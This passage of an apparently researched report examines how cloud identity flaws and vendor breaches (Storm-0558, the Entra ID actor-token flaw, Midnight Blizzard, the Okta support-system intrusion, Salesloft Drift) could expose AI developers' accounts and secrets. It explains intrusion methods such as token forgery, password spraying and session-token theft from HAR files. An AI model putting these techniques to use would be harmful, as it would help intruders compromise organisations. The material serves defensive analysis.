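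An AI developer would have been exposed mainly through its email and any outside services with faulty token checks. According to Wiz's analysis, an internal tool that accepted only the developer's own work accounts would have rejected the forged tokens. It would have done so because the thieves had a consumer key, and Microsoft found no sign that they had obtained any keys for business accounts.

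### What a customer could have done

The victims' own sign-in settings could not have stopped Storm-0558 from reading their mail, because a forged token bypasses those settings. The faulty check was in Microsoft's code, and only Microsoft could withdraw the key. When it announced its fixes, Microsoft told customers they did not need to take any action. BTW Media reported that CISA and the FBI also advised that mitigation was Microsoft's responsibility because the affected systems were in its cloud.

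US government guidance now treats this as a general problem with rented identity services. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft that NIST prepared with CISA and the National Security Agency, makes the cloud provider responsible for issuing and signing tokens. It also acknowledges that agencies do not always have the visibility they need into the services they buy. NIST published the final version in September 2026.

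The State Department did about as well as a customer could. It paid for the log, wrote its own alert and followed up on a warning that looked like another false alarm. This exposed the intrusion and probably saved other victims from weeks of further spying. But Storm-0558 was already reading the department's mail when the alert went off, and no setting available to State would have made Exchange Online reject the forged tokens.

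## Flaws in a shared identity service that cross customer boundaries

A cross-tenant flaw is a fault in a shared service that lets someone in one tenant reach another. Storm-0558 needed a stolen key to read other organisations' mail, but a cross-tenant flaw can give an attacker similar access without one. The attacker may be another customer who requests something in someone else's tenant and receives it because the service doesn't block the request.

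Anyone who notices a cross-tenant flaw may be able to exploit it, whereas stealing a signing key usually requires breaking into the provider, which few groups can do. The provider can respond to a stolen key by revoking it and searching for tokens signed with it. To fix a cross-tenant flaw, it has to correct its own software, and the intruder may have used genuine tokens, which are harder to identify.

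Microsoft disclosed three such problems in or around Entra ID between September 2025 and November 2026. They differ greatly in what an attacker could reach and how much Microsoft has explained.

### The actor token flaw of 2025

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a way to act as any user in almost any Entra ID tenant. In *One Token to rule them all* (2025), he called the flaw the most impactful he would probably ever find in Entra ID.

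The flaw combined a poorly protected kind of token with a missing check. Microsoft's services use "actor tokens" to communicate with each other. When Exchange makes a request to another service on a user's behalf, it sends an actor token with a message naming the user. Entra ID signs the token, but the message is unsigned, so whoever holds the token can name a different user. An actor token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could cancel it early. It also bypassed Conditional Access, the rules a customer sets to block or challenge risky sign-ins.

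These tokens were meant for Microsoft's own services, but Mollema could request one from his test tenant. He sent it to the Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing a tenant's users, groups and settings. The interface should have checked that the token came from the same tenant as the user named in the message. Mollema deliberately mismatched the two and expected a refusal, but the interface accepted the token. He then read data in other test tenants he was allowed to use.

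An attacker also needed the target tenant's identifier, which is public, and the identifier of a user in that tenant. Mollema judged user identifiers easy enough to obtain that an attacker could have taken over any tenant, except probably those in Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate deployments with their own signing keys. He could not test this exception because he had no access to a national cloud.

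An attacker could pose as a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant, and so create accounts, change settings, access Microsoft 365 and gain rights over the company's Azure subscriptions. OpenAI used Entra ID for its research systems in 2024, and any developer with a similar arrangement in July 2025 would have been exposed, with no setting of its own that could have blocked the attack.

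An attacker could also have used the flaw to move from one company to the next. Companies often invite outsiders into their tenants as guests, and a guest's record held enough information to impersonate that person in their home tenant. Microsoft's consultants are guests of many customers, so Mollema expected Microsoft's own tenant to be among the first compromised. He estimated that an attacker could have gathered, within minutes, the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants. He tested only the individual steps, and only in his own tenants. But each step worked, and an attacker could plausibly have reached several AI developers in one session.

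Victims would have seen little evidence of such an attack. Microsoft kept no log of the actor tokens it issued, and any such log would have been in the attacker's tenant, not the victim's. The Azure AD Graph also did not log read requests. An intruder could therefore have copied staff details, security rules and stored BitLocker keys, which unlock encrypted Windows disks, without leaving a record.

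Changes to a tenant usually appeared in its audit log, but they looked like the work of a real administrator. Mollema and two other researchers found that these entries could be recognized because they paired the administrator's account name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search that customers could run to find them.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on July 17. In August, Microsoft stopped customers from obtaining actor tokens for the old interface. It told Mollema that it had found no abuse in its internal records. Only Microsoft could make that check, and Mollema does not say when the flaw began, so outsiders cannot tell how far back the check had to go.

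Customers first heard of the flaw on September 4, seven weeks after the fix, when Microsoft published it as CVE-2025-55241 in a public catalogue of security flaws. The entry, MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, but its description only repeats the title. The Stack called Microsoft's own notice "bare-bones". Customers did not learn that the flaw had put their whole tenant at risk until Mollema's post on September 17.

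### The August 2026 flaw and the mistaken report of exploitation

On August 20, 2026, Microsoft disclosed another Entra ID flaw with a score of 10.0, CVE-2026-69836, found by Microsoft security engineer Robert Fitzpatrick. According to Microsoft, Entra ID converted outside data into program objects without properly checking it first, a fault known as deserialization of untrusted data. An attacker could use the flaw to run code in the service over a network, without an account or any action by a user.

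Code running inside the identity service could be even more dangerous than a token that works across tenants, because the attacker would be operating within the provider's own systems. But Microsoft has not disclosed which part of Entra ID had the fault or what the code could have reached. The severity rating indicates that the damage could extend beyond the flawed component, so access to customers' tenants is a reasonable fear, though Microsoft has not confirmed it.

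Press reports conflict on whether attackers exploited the flaw. *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* (Markovic, 2026) and *Microsoft Patches Entra ID RCE Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) both reported that they had. Both reports were reasonable because Microsoft's advisory originally listed the flaw as exploited.

Microsoft changed the entry to "No" on August 21, after a reporter asked about it, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw* (2026). Microsoft wrote in its revision note, "This vulnerability was not exploited in the wild." The reports of exploitation are therefore based on an entry that Microsoft has withdrawn, and there is no other public evidence of an attack.

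Cybersecurity Dive noted that Microsoft gave no immediate explanation for the change. A clerical error is the most likely cause, since Microsoft described the revision as purely informational and rates working attack code for the flaw as unproven. Still, customers had no evidence of their own to determine whether "Yes" or "No" was correct.

### The Entra Connect Health incident

Attackers did use the third flaw, which was in Entra Connect Health, a cloud service that lets administrators monitor their on-premises identity servers. In November 2026 Microsoft told affected customers that someone had used the flaw to read details of their tenants.

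Microsoft sent this notice to customers through Azure Service Health, its channel for service warnings, and an administrator shared a copy on Reddit. KBY Technologies' *Entra Connect Health Flaw* reported on November 23 that the company could not read the original and that, according to the administrator, there was no public advisory or CVE number yet. The public account therefore comes from press reports, which agree on the main points.

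Microsoft introduced the fault on July 23, found it on November 9 and fixed it on November 19. It has not disclosed when the attackers' access began, so they may have read data at any time in those months. It also has not named the attackers or said how many tenants were affected. *Entra Connect Health flaw exploited to read tenant metadata* (Reyes, 2026) reports that more than a dozen administrators wrote on Reddit that they had received the notice, and that some companies that manage IT for others had received it for several clients.

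The data included the email addresses of administrators and technical contacts, each tenant's name and domain, its Entra licence level and the time it last synchronised its directory. Microsoft said passwords, tokens and valid keys were not exposed. The service did return an expired, harmless certificate for an internal system that Microsoft had shut down in late 2024. Microsoft had never removed the certificate from storage, much as it had left the 2016 signing key on its trusted list.

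Faisal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* that the fault also allowed, in principle, changes to monitoring settings, but Microsoft found no sign of any such changes. The main danger is phishing, because a fake warning about a failed synchronisation is much more convincing when it reaches the right administrator and names the right tenant.

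A record like this would help an attacker target an AI developer by confirming that the company uses Entra ID, which few developers disclose, and supplying the addresses of the people who run it. Nobody has reported that the affected tenants included an AI developer's.

| Flaw | Who found it | What an attacker could reach | Could customers have seen an attack? | Did customers have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
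| Actor tokens (CVE-2025-55241) | Dirk-jan Mollema, an outside researcher | Nearly any Entra ID tenant, and through it Microsoft 365 and Azure | Not if the attacker only read data; changes usually appeared in the audit log | No |
| CVE-2026-69836 | Robert Fitzpatrick of Microsoft | The inside of Entra ID; Microsoft has not disclosed the effect on tenants | Unknown | No |
| Entra Connect Health | Microsoft | Tenant details and administrators' email addresses | Unknown; Microsoft notified those affected | Not to repair it, but Microsoft advised precautions against phishing |

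### A missing check in Oracle's cloud

Other providers have had cross-tenant flaws. In 2022 Wiz found one in Oracle's cloud and named it AttachMe. Oracle's customers store data on volumes, which are virtual disks they attach to their rented machines. When a customer asked to attach a volume, the service did not check whether that customer had permission to use it.

Anyone who knew the identifier of an Oracle cloud storage volume could attach it to their own machine and read or alter its contents, if the volume was not in use or its owner had set it up for sharing. Oracle fixed the fault within a day of Wiz's report, and customers did not have to install anything.

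AttachMe was much narrower than the actor token flaw. An attacker needed the identifier of each volume and could not take over the tenant it belonged to. But the attacker did not need to impersonate anyone, so strict sign-in rules would not have helped. If a developer had left its model weights on a detached volume, a stranger with the volume's identifier could have copied them.

### What "no customer action required" means

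Microsoft marked both Entra ID flaws that have CVE numbers as needing no action from customers, which was true of the repair. When companies run their own software, each has to install the fix, and attackers target the slow ones. A provider can repair a shared service once for all its customers. Microsoft closed the actor token flaw three days after Mollema reported it, faster than most companies could update their own servers.

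Central fixes are not always that quick. Microsoft took ten days to fix Connect Health after finding the flaw. Customers did not know about the flaw, so they could neither speed up the fix nor protect themselves in the meantime.

The phrase can also lead customers to think they have nothing to investigate. SecurityWeek fairly argued that Microsoft's wording in September 2025 disguised a far greater threat. A cautious AI developer would have wanted to search its audit log for disguised changes and consider replacing any BitLocker keys stored in Entra ID. Mollema published his search two months after the fix, so only customers who kept their logs for longer than that could check the period when the flaw was open.

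The notices make it hard to know when such a search is worthwhile. CIRCL's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) records another critical flaw, which Microsoft published in January 2026. The entry has the same title as the one for the actor token flaw, and its summary again only repeats the title. A customer cannot tell from the wording which of the two flaws could have given an attacker access to almost every tenant in the public cloud. Customers know this about the actor token flaw only because an outside researcher found it and chose to explain it.

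Microsoft publishes these CVE entries even though customers have nothing to install. Some delay and vagueness are defensible, because a detailed notice could help attackers find similar flaws that Microsoft has not yet fixed. But once a fix is in place everywhere, Microsoft could tell customers how long the flaw was open, which data it exposed and which log entries would reveal its use, without describing how to carry out the attack. The Connect Health notice came closer to this than either CVE entry, since it gave dates and listed the exposed data.

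Customers also cannot inspect the service to check whether a fix is complete, so a developer that uses Entra ID has to trust Microsoft's search for remaining faults. Mollema credits Microsoft with searching for variants of his flaw in other services and restricting actor tokens for the old interface to its internal services, but says it has not disclosed how many of its services still rely on such tokens. Practical 365 noted that the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security programme that Microsoft began in November 2023.

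## The Russian intelligence intrusion into Microsoft's corporate systems

Storm-0558 used forged authentication tokens to get into mailboxes that Microsoft runs for its customers. A few months later, Midnight Blizzard broke into the mailboxes of Microsoft's own staff. It found passwords and keys that customers had emailed to the company, then tried to use them. An AI developer could have a password or key stolen this way even if the cloud service it rents had no flaw and its own settings were secure.

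Midnight Blizzard had used a supplier to reach customers before. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, it put malicious code into a software update and then targeted about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024).

### From a test account to executives' email

The intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft (2024) disclosed it on January 19, 2024. The group first got into an account in an old test tenant through a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts.

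Microsoft gave more detail on January 25. The test account did not have multi-factor authentication, so the attackers needed only its password to sign in. They targeted a limited number of accounts and made few attempts on each, to avoid triggering alarms or locking the accounts. They also sent their traffic through home internet connections, which made the sign-ins seem to come from ordinary households. The addresses changed too often for defenders to recognise the group by them.

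From the test account, the group found an old test application, a program with its own identity and permissions, that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The group took over this application, created more applications and gave them permission to open staff mailboxes. Applications authorised in this way can keep working after the owner closes the account the attacker first used.

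Midnight Blizzard read a "very small percentage" of Microsoft's corporate mailboxes and took some emails and attached documents. The mailboxes belonged to senior leaders and to staff in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. Microsoft's investigators believe the group first looked for information about itself. An intelligence service would want to know how its targets detect it. The search also led the group to staff who handle security problems, whose email is a likely place to find customers' passwords.

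Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, about seven weeks after it began, by reviewing records of how programs had accessed its mail. It removed the group's access to the mailboxes on or about January 13, according to its notice to investors, *Form 8-K* (2024).

In its first post, Microsoft said the attack "was not the result of a vulnerability in Microsoft products or services." This is true in the narrow sense that the software worked as designed, but Microsoft had left an old account without multi-factor authentication, which it urges its customers to use, and an old application with access it should not have had. Fixing either would probably have stopped the attack. Microsoft acknowledged that its current rules would require multi-factor authentication if the same team set up the tenant today. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, said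 at a June 2024 hearing that basic security tools, which Microsoft had not turned on, would have stopped the intrusion (House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025)).

### What Microsoft ruled out in January and in March

In its January post, Microsoft said that, "to date," there was "no evidence" that the group had "any access to customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems." It said its investigation was continuing.

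Seven weeks later, Microsoft had to revise part of that statement. Microsoft (2024) reported on March 8 that the group was using information from the stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had got into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft now said it had so far found "no evidence that Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems have been compromised".

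| Type of system | Microsoft's position on January 19, 2024 | Microsoft's position on March 8, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff email | The group read some accounts | The group was using what it had stolen |
| Source code | No evidence of access | The group had accessed some repositories |
| Other internal systems | No specific statement | The group had accessed some |
| Customers' systems | No evidence of access to "customer environments" | No evidence of compromise of "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems"; the group was trying to use customers' secrets |
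| Production systems | No evidence of access | No separate statement |
| AI systems | No evidence of access | No statement |

The January post may have been accurate when Microsoft published it, because Microsoft did not date the source code access it disclosed in March, which may have happened later. But a customer who read only the January post would have been far too reassured, and Microsoft no longer mentioned "customer environments" in the March post.

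That change of wording matters because someone who signs in to a customer's tenant with a stolen password gets into the customer's environment without compromising the system that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft's March assurance did not rule out break-ins of this kind, and at least one had already happened, at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Microsoft's March statement left out "AI systems", the part of its January assurance most relevant to AI developers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2024, and it did not explain whether the phrase covered only its own AI products or also the machines on which OpenAI trained its models. It may have omitted the phrase in March because it had nothing new to report, but it gave the January assurance before it knew that the group had reached source code and internal systems.

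The source code could also have lasting value to the group, because someone who can read a provider's code can look for mistakes like the missing checks in Exchange Online and the Azure AD Graph without relying on trial and error. A Microsoft spokesman would not say which code the group had accessed or what it had gained from it (Bajak, 2024, *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained*). Microsoft warned that the group might be using the stolen information "to accumulate a picture of areas to attack".

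### Why a provider's email matters to its customers

Customers write to their cloud provider when something breaks. An engineer trying to solve a problem quickly may paste in a password, certificate or access key so that the person at the other end can test it. Microsoft confirmed in March that customers and its own staff had shared secrets of different types by email, and that Midnight Blizzard was attempting to use secrets it had found. (Customers also send secrets through support systems, which attackers have raided separately.)

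A secret sent by email stays in the mailbox until someone deletes the message, and it works until it expires or someone changes it. The customer has no reason to change it, because the theft happens on the provider's side. The customer's own records may show nothing until the thief signs in, and that sign-in looks genuine.

This kind of theft is easier to repair than the theft of a signing key. Only Microsoft could withdraw the key that Storm-0558 stole, whereas any customer can replace its own stolen password within minutes of learning of the theft. The damage therefore depends largely on how quickly the provider works out what the thief took and tells the customer. Microsoft had to search the stolen emails for secrets and notified customers as it found them, while the group could search the same emails.

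Microsoft reported that some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, grew as much as tenfold in February from an already large volume in January. In written testimony for the June hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the SVR's hackers used to withdraw when discovered, but that over the previous six months they had put more resources into what was in effect "hand-to-hand combat to control a computer environment".

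### One second inside Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs is the clearest public example of a customer whose emailed secret the group used. *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024) reports that, according to officials, the hackers found a single set of credentials in the stolen emails and used it around January 2024 to access a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account for one second.

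Officials thought the group was checking whether the credentials worked, presumably as a step towards breaking into the department's network. The department's press secretary, Terrence Hayes, told Military Times that the intruders had not compromised any patient data (Air Force Times, 2024). They had entered Azure Government, Microsoft's platform for public agencies.

Microsoft notified the department in March. The department then changed the exposed credentials and other login details across its Microsoft environments. It also reviewed the emails that the hackers had accessed and found no other credentials or sensitive messages.

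The sign-in did little harm, but the defences that should have prevented it failed. The credentials were genuine and still valid, and the department apparently learned of the theft only when Microsoft told it, about two months after the sign-in. Fortunately, the credentials opened only a test environment, though Microsoft's own case shows that a test environment can lead to more important systems. A key to an AI developer's production storage would have worked just as quickly.

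### The emergency directive to federal agencies

The US government treated the theft as a danger to every civilian agency that had corresponded with the compromised accounts. CISA called the compromise "a grave and unacceptable risk to agencies" in *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive that civilian federal agencies had to follow. The directive did not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

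Agencies had to send their first status reports by April 8, so they must have received the directive before CISA (2024) made it public on April 11. By then, Microsoft and CISA had notified every agency whose emails they knew the group had stolen.

Agencies that knew or suspected that the group had a working secret had to replace it immediately. By April 30 they also had to reset credentials in connected applications, shut down any applications they no longer needed, and search their sign-in and token records for misuse.

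Every affected agency, including those with no known stolen secret, also had to identify the full content of its correspondence with the compromised accounts and assess the possible damage by the same date. This was a sensible precaution, because an agency's staff might recognise a password or a sensitive detail that Microsoft's search had missed. If they did, they had to tell CISA and take the same steps.

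Agencies depended on Microsoft to know where to look. Microsoft agreed to give them metadata (details about a message rather than its text) for stolen emails that contained secrets, and for all stolen federal correspondence if a joint federal investigative task force requested it. CISA promised instructions for accessing the content.

CISA closed the directive in January 2026, along with nine others, after almost two years in force. SecurityWeek's *CISA Closes 10 Emergency Directives as Vulnerability Catalog Takes Over* reported that, according to CISA, the directive had achieved its objectives. The directive also required CISA to report on agencies' progress to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the White House budget office by September 2024. CISA did not include the number of affected agencies in the public directive.

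No comparable order covered private companies, although CISA warned that organisations outside the government might also have had emails stolen. An AI developer that had exchanged emails with the compromised accounts would have had to rely on Microsoft's notice and decide for itself how thoroughly to investigate.

### Later notices to customers

Microsoft said on June 27, 2024, more than five months after first disclosing the intrusion, that it was still notifying affected customers. Bloomberg found that some already knew about the theft and were now learning which emails the group had read, while others were hearing about it for the first time.

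Microsoft had built a secure system where customers could read the stolen messages, and its notice asked each customer to follow a link and name someone to review them. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Alerts More Customers to Email Theft in Expanding Midnight Blizzard Hack*, surprised customers posted screenshots on social media, and Bloomberg reported that some asked on Reddit whether the message was a phishing attempt. Their suspicion was reasonable, because a phisher might also send an unexpected email about Russian hackers with a link to follow, and Midnight Blizzard now knew who at each customer wrote to Microsoft.

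Most of the emails that customers have described were harmless. Microsoft notified more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The General Land Office learned that the group had taken 11 of its emails, mostly about technical support, and said they contained nothing an attacker could use. The Texas Workforce Commission said Microsoft had told it that the attack affected its email, but had not told it what the hackers might have read.

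The US Agency for Global Media, which provides news in countries that restrict the press, said it had lost no sensitive data. The Peace Corps said its staff were able to "mitigate the vulnerability" after Microsoft's notice. This suggests there was something to fix, but the Peace Corps declined to comment further.

Britain's Home Office reported a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, on May 2, almost four months after Microsoft's first disclosure. A spokesperson told The Record there was no evidence that anyone had compromised the department's own systems. The ICO (2024) confirmed that it had the report but withheld the details, partly on national security grounds.

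These assessments come from the victims, who each had a reason to play down the damage. They are still plausible, because most messages between a customer and its software supplier are routine, and only the few that contain a working credential are dangerous.

### The parallel intrusion at Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Five days after Microsoft's disclosure, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and cloud services, announced that the same group had apparently broken into its email too. HPE had been notified of the intrusion on December 12, 2023, according to its filing, available in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). The company told CRN that the affected system was Microsoft Office 365 (*HPE Hit By Midnight Blizzard Attack*).

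The theft had started in May 2023, according to passages of the filing quoted in *Hewlett Packard E-Mails Exfiltrated by Midnight Blizzard* (Mackie, 2024). The attackers took data from a small percentage of HPE's mailboxes, including those of cybersecurity staff. HPE believed the intrusion was connected to an earlier theft of a limited number of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. It later told Maryland's attorney general that the incident might affect the personal information of 33 state residents (Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Notice of Data Event*).

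The break-in at HPE did not result from the one at Microsoft, because it began about six months earlier. Unless evidence emerges that a fault at Microsoft helped, it counts as an ordinary break-in to a single customer's account. But it shows that the group was already collecting email from a large technology company and was interested in security staff there, as it was at Microsoft.

A month before Microsoft discovered Midnight Blizzard in its own email, someone told HPE that they suspected the group of reading HPE's Office 365 email. Bajak reported that HPE would not say who had notified it.

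### What remains unknown

Microsoft declined to name the customers it notified, and in July 2024 it was still unclear how many there were. The number whose emails contained a working secret would be smaller. Britain's regulator found seven breach reports from public authorities between November 2023 and July 2024 that mentioned Microsoft's cloud services, but it withheld nearly all the details, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved this intrusion.

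None of the customers that have publicly acknowledged losing emails is an AI developer, but this is only weak evidence that none was affected. Almost all of those customers are public bodies, which have to answer questions from reporters and legislators. A private company that received the same notice could have changed its passwords without telling anyone.

OpenAI is the AI developer whose information was most likely to be in the stolen emails. In late 2023 it ran its research on Azure, and its managers and engineers must have written to Microsoft often. Some of Microsoft's senior leaders and lawyers, the kinds of staff whose email the group read, would have worked on the partnership. The stolen emails therefore very likely mentioned OpenAI, but nobody has reported that they included its secrets. Microsoft's January assurance about AI systems does not rule this out, because it covered only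 access to the systems.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft ever fully removed the group. Microsoft shut the attackers out of the mailboxes in January, but its *Form 8-K/A* (2024), an update filed with the US securities regulator in March, described the attack as "ongoing" and warned that "further unauthorized access may occur." Bajak reported at the time that Microsoft was still trying to evict the hackers. The Cyber Safety Review Board cited the case that spring as evidence that Microsoft had not yet fixed its security problems, and Smith apologised to the victims in June.

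Microsoft does not appear to have announced since then that it evicted the group. It may well have done so even without an announcement, because companies do not always announce the end of an incident. CISA's closure of its directive does not show whether the group was evicted, because the directive covered agencies' own passwords and accounts, not Microsoft's network. Rappler reported that the Russian government had not responded to Microsoft's allegations by late June 2024.

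## Customer secrets held in vendors' support systems

Midnight Blizzard found customers' passwords and keys in Microsoft's corporate email. Vendors' support systems pose a similar danger to AI developers, partly because support staff ask customers for files that contain secrets.

### How secrets get into support tickets

When a web page fails for only one customer, a support engineer often asks that customer for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website. The recording can include a session token, which keeps the user signed in. Like a forged access token, a copied session token lets a thief act as the user without a password or second check.

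Customers also paste secrets into the text of support cases, as they did in emails to Microsoft. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, does not ask for keys or passwords in support cases but acknowledged that customers sometimes include them (Cloudflare, 2025).

Vendors usually keep support tickets apart from the product itself, often in software rented from another company, such as Salesforce or Zendesk. This helps keep an intruder in the ticket system out of the product, but vendors may guard the ticket system less strictly. After an intruder broke into the support system of Okta, an identity provider, in 2023, Okta stressed in its first notice that the system was separate from the production service. The separation did little to protect customers whose files the intruder had copied, because the production service accepted the tokens in those files.

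### The Okta intrusion of 2023

Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), reported in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an intruder had access to support files from September 28 to October 17, 2023. The files belonged to 134 of Okta's more than 18,000 customers at the time. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to take over the sessions of five customers.

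The intruder got in through a service account (an account for a program rather than a person) that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got them by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device.

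KrebsOnSecurity (2023) explained that service accounts generally cannot use multi-factor authentication. It also quoted Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, who argued that Okta should have limited which network addresses could access the account. That would probably have stopped an outsider who had only the password.

Three of the five customers have published their own accounts, and all three noticed the attack before Okta told them about it.

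| Customer | Noticed the attack | First sign | Learned that Okta was the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | September 29 | An unexpected email about a report on administrators | October 20 |
| BeyondTrust | October 2 | Alerts about an administrator's account | October 19 |
| Cloudflare | October 18 | Its own monitoring | Traced the attack to Okta itself, over 24 hours before Okta's notice |

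1Password, which makes a password manager, used Okta to manage its employees' applications. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, a 1Password IT employee received an email suggesting that they had requested a list of administrators, which they had not. Canahuati (2023) wrote in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* that the company immediately stopped the activity and found that no user data had been compromised.

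1Password reported the activity to Okta the same day, but Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. This was a natural guess, since most session thefts start on the customer's side, and Microsoft's analysts had made a similar guess about Storm-0558 a few months earlier. Okta's records also seemed to show that nobody had opened 1Password's file until after the attack. Only later logs confirmed that the token had come from Okta.

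The second report, from the security company BeyondTrust, was harder to dismiss. On October 2 an Okta support agent asked a BeyondTrust administrator for a HAR file. BeyondTrust (2023) found that someone tried to use the administrator's session within 30 minutes of the upload. The timing suggests that the intruder was watching for new files.

BeyondTrust let administrators open Okta's control panel only from company-managed devices, which blocked the intruder at first. But the rule did not cover Okta's API in the same way, and the intruder used the API to create an account named to resemble BeyondTrust's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring raised an alert, and staff disabled the account before the intruder could use it. By the next day they had ruled out a breach of their own systems and told Okta that its support organisation was probably compromised.

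Okta took another 16 days to agree. The support system recorded one kind of event when someone opened a file from inside a support case and a different kind when someone opened it from a general list of files. For 14 days Okta's investigators checked only the first kind, but the intruder had used the list. On October 13 BeyondTrust gave Okta a network address the intruder had used, and within three days Okta found the service account.

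Okta disabled the account on October 17 and cancelled the tokens in the files it knew the intruder had taken, but its records were missing the last hours of the intruder's access. On October 18 someone used a token from a Cloudflare support ticket to get into Cloudflare's Okta tenant and compromise two employees' accounts (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023, *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*). Okta found the remaining stolen files on October 19. Cloudflare's token was probably in one of them, which would explain why it still worked a day after Okta had shut the intruder out.

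### How Okta's count grew

Okta first described the number of affected customers as "very small", KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported on October 20. In a public notice that day, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023), Okta told customers who had not heard from the company that their Okta environment and support tickets were not affected. On November 3, Okta put the number at 134.

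On November 29 Okta disclosed that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system. Cybersecurity Help's *Okta says October 2023 breach impacted all customer support system users* explained that Okta's staff had rerun the intruder's reports and noticed that one file's size did not match. The exceptions included customers in two high-security government environments, which had a separate support system.

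For nearly 97 percent of these users, the intruder got only a name and an email address. But many of them were Okta administrators, and about 6 percent of Okta's customers, more than 1,000 companies, let administrators sign in without multi-factor authentication. The list would help a phisher target the people who run sign-in at thousands of companies, as would the addresses exposed through Entra Connect Health.

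The October notice may have been accurate about environments and tickets, but it gave most customers no reason to warn their administrators for almost six weeks. According to Okta, an outside forensics firm, Stroz Friedberg, later found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had reported. Okta did not publish the names of the 134 customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were AI developers.

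### Cloudflare's second intrusion

Cloudflare contained the October attack within hours and then tried to replace the thousands of credentials the intruder might have taken, but it missed four. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas wrote in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff had left one access token and three service accounts unchanged because they mistakenly believed nobody used them.

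On November 14, 27 days after the October attack, someone began trying these credentials on Cloudflare's systems. The attempts failed on Okta and on Cloudflare's customer dashboard. The next day the intruder got into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, both of which ran on Atlassian software. One of the forgotten service accounts had administrative access to the bug database, which allowed the intruder to create a normal-looking user account and later install software that kept a connection open.

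The intruder read 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and 36 of roughly two million tickets. They chose carefully, since the tickets covered topics such as replacing secrets, bypassing multi-factor authentication and Cloudflare's response to the Okta break-in. They also viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 to the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not tell whether they took the copies off the server, so it assumed that they had.

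The intruder triggered an automatic alert on November 23 by adding the service account to an administrators' group. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes later, and the last sign of the intruder was the next morning. Cloudflare believes the attacker worked for a government and wanted lasting access to its global network.

Cloudflare found no evidence that the intruder had reached its network, customer databases or AI models. It credits its internal barriers and physical security keys, and the security company CrowdStrike reached similar conclusions in a separate investigation. But much of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on the clean-up until January 5, replacing more than 5,000 credentials and examining 4,893 systems. The intruder had also tried and failed to enter a new data centre in Brazil, and Cloudflare replaced equipment there even though the manufacturers had found nothing wrong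 with it.

An AI developer could lose more from a similar mistake. Cloudflare considers its source code less valuable than that of companies that sell installable software, and it already publishes much of its code. An AI developer's wiki and repositories might reveal unpublished training methods and where its weights are stored.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6395 stole access tokens from Salesloft and used them to copy support records from many of its customers at once, whereas the intruder at Okta had taken files one customer at a time. Salesloft's Drift product puts a chat assistant on company websites. It connected to each customer's Salesforce account, where many companies keep sales records and support cases, and held an access token for each connection.

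According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott, the group had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. It used them from August 8 to at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the thefts, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judge that the group was mainly after credentials. After copying the records, the group searched them for passwords and for keys to other services, including AWS. A support case about a marketing tool could therefore have given the group access to a company's cloud account.

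Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on August 20. Eight days later, Google found that the group had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised. The group had gained access with tokens that customers had authorised for Drift, not through a failure of Salesforce's core platform or Google Workspace.

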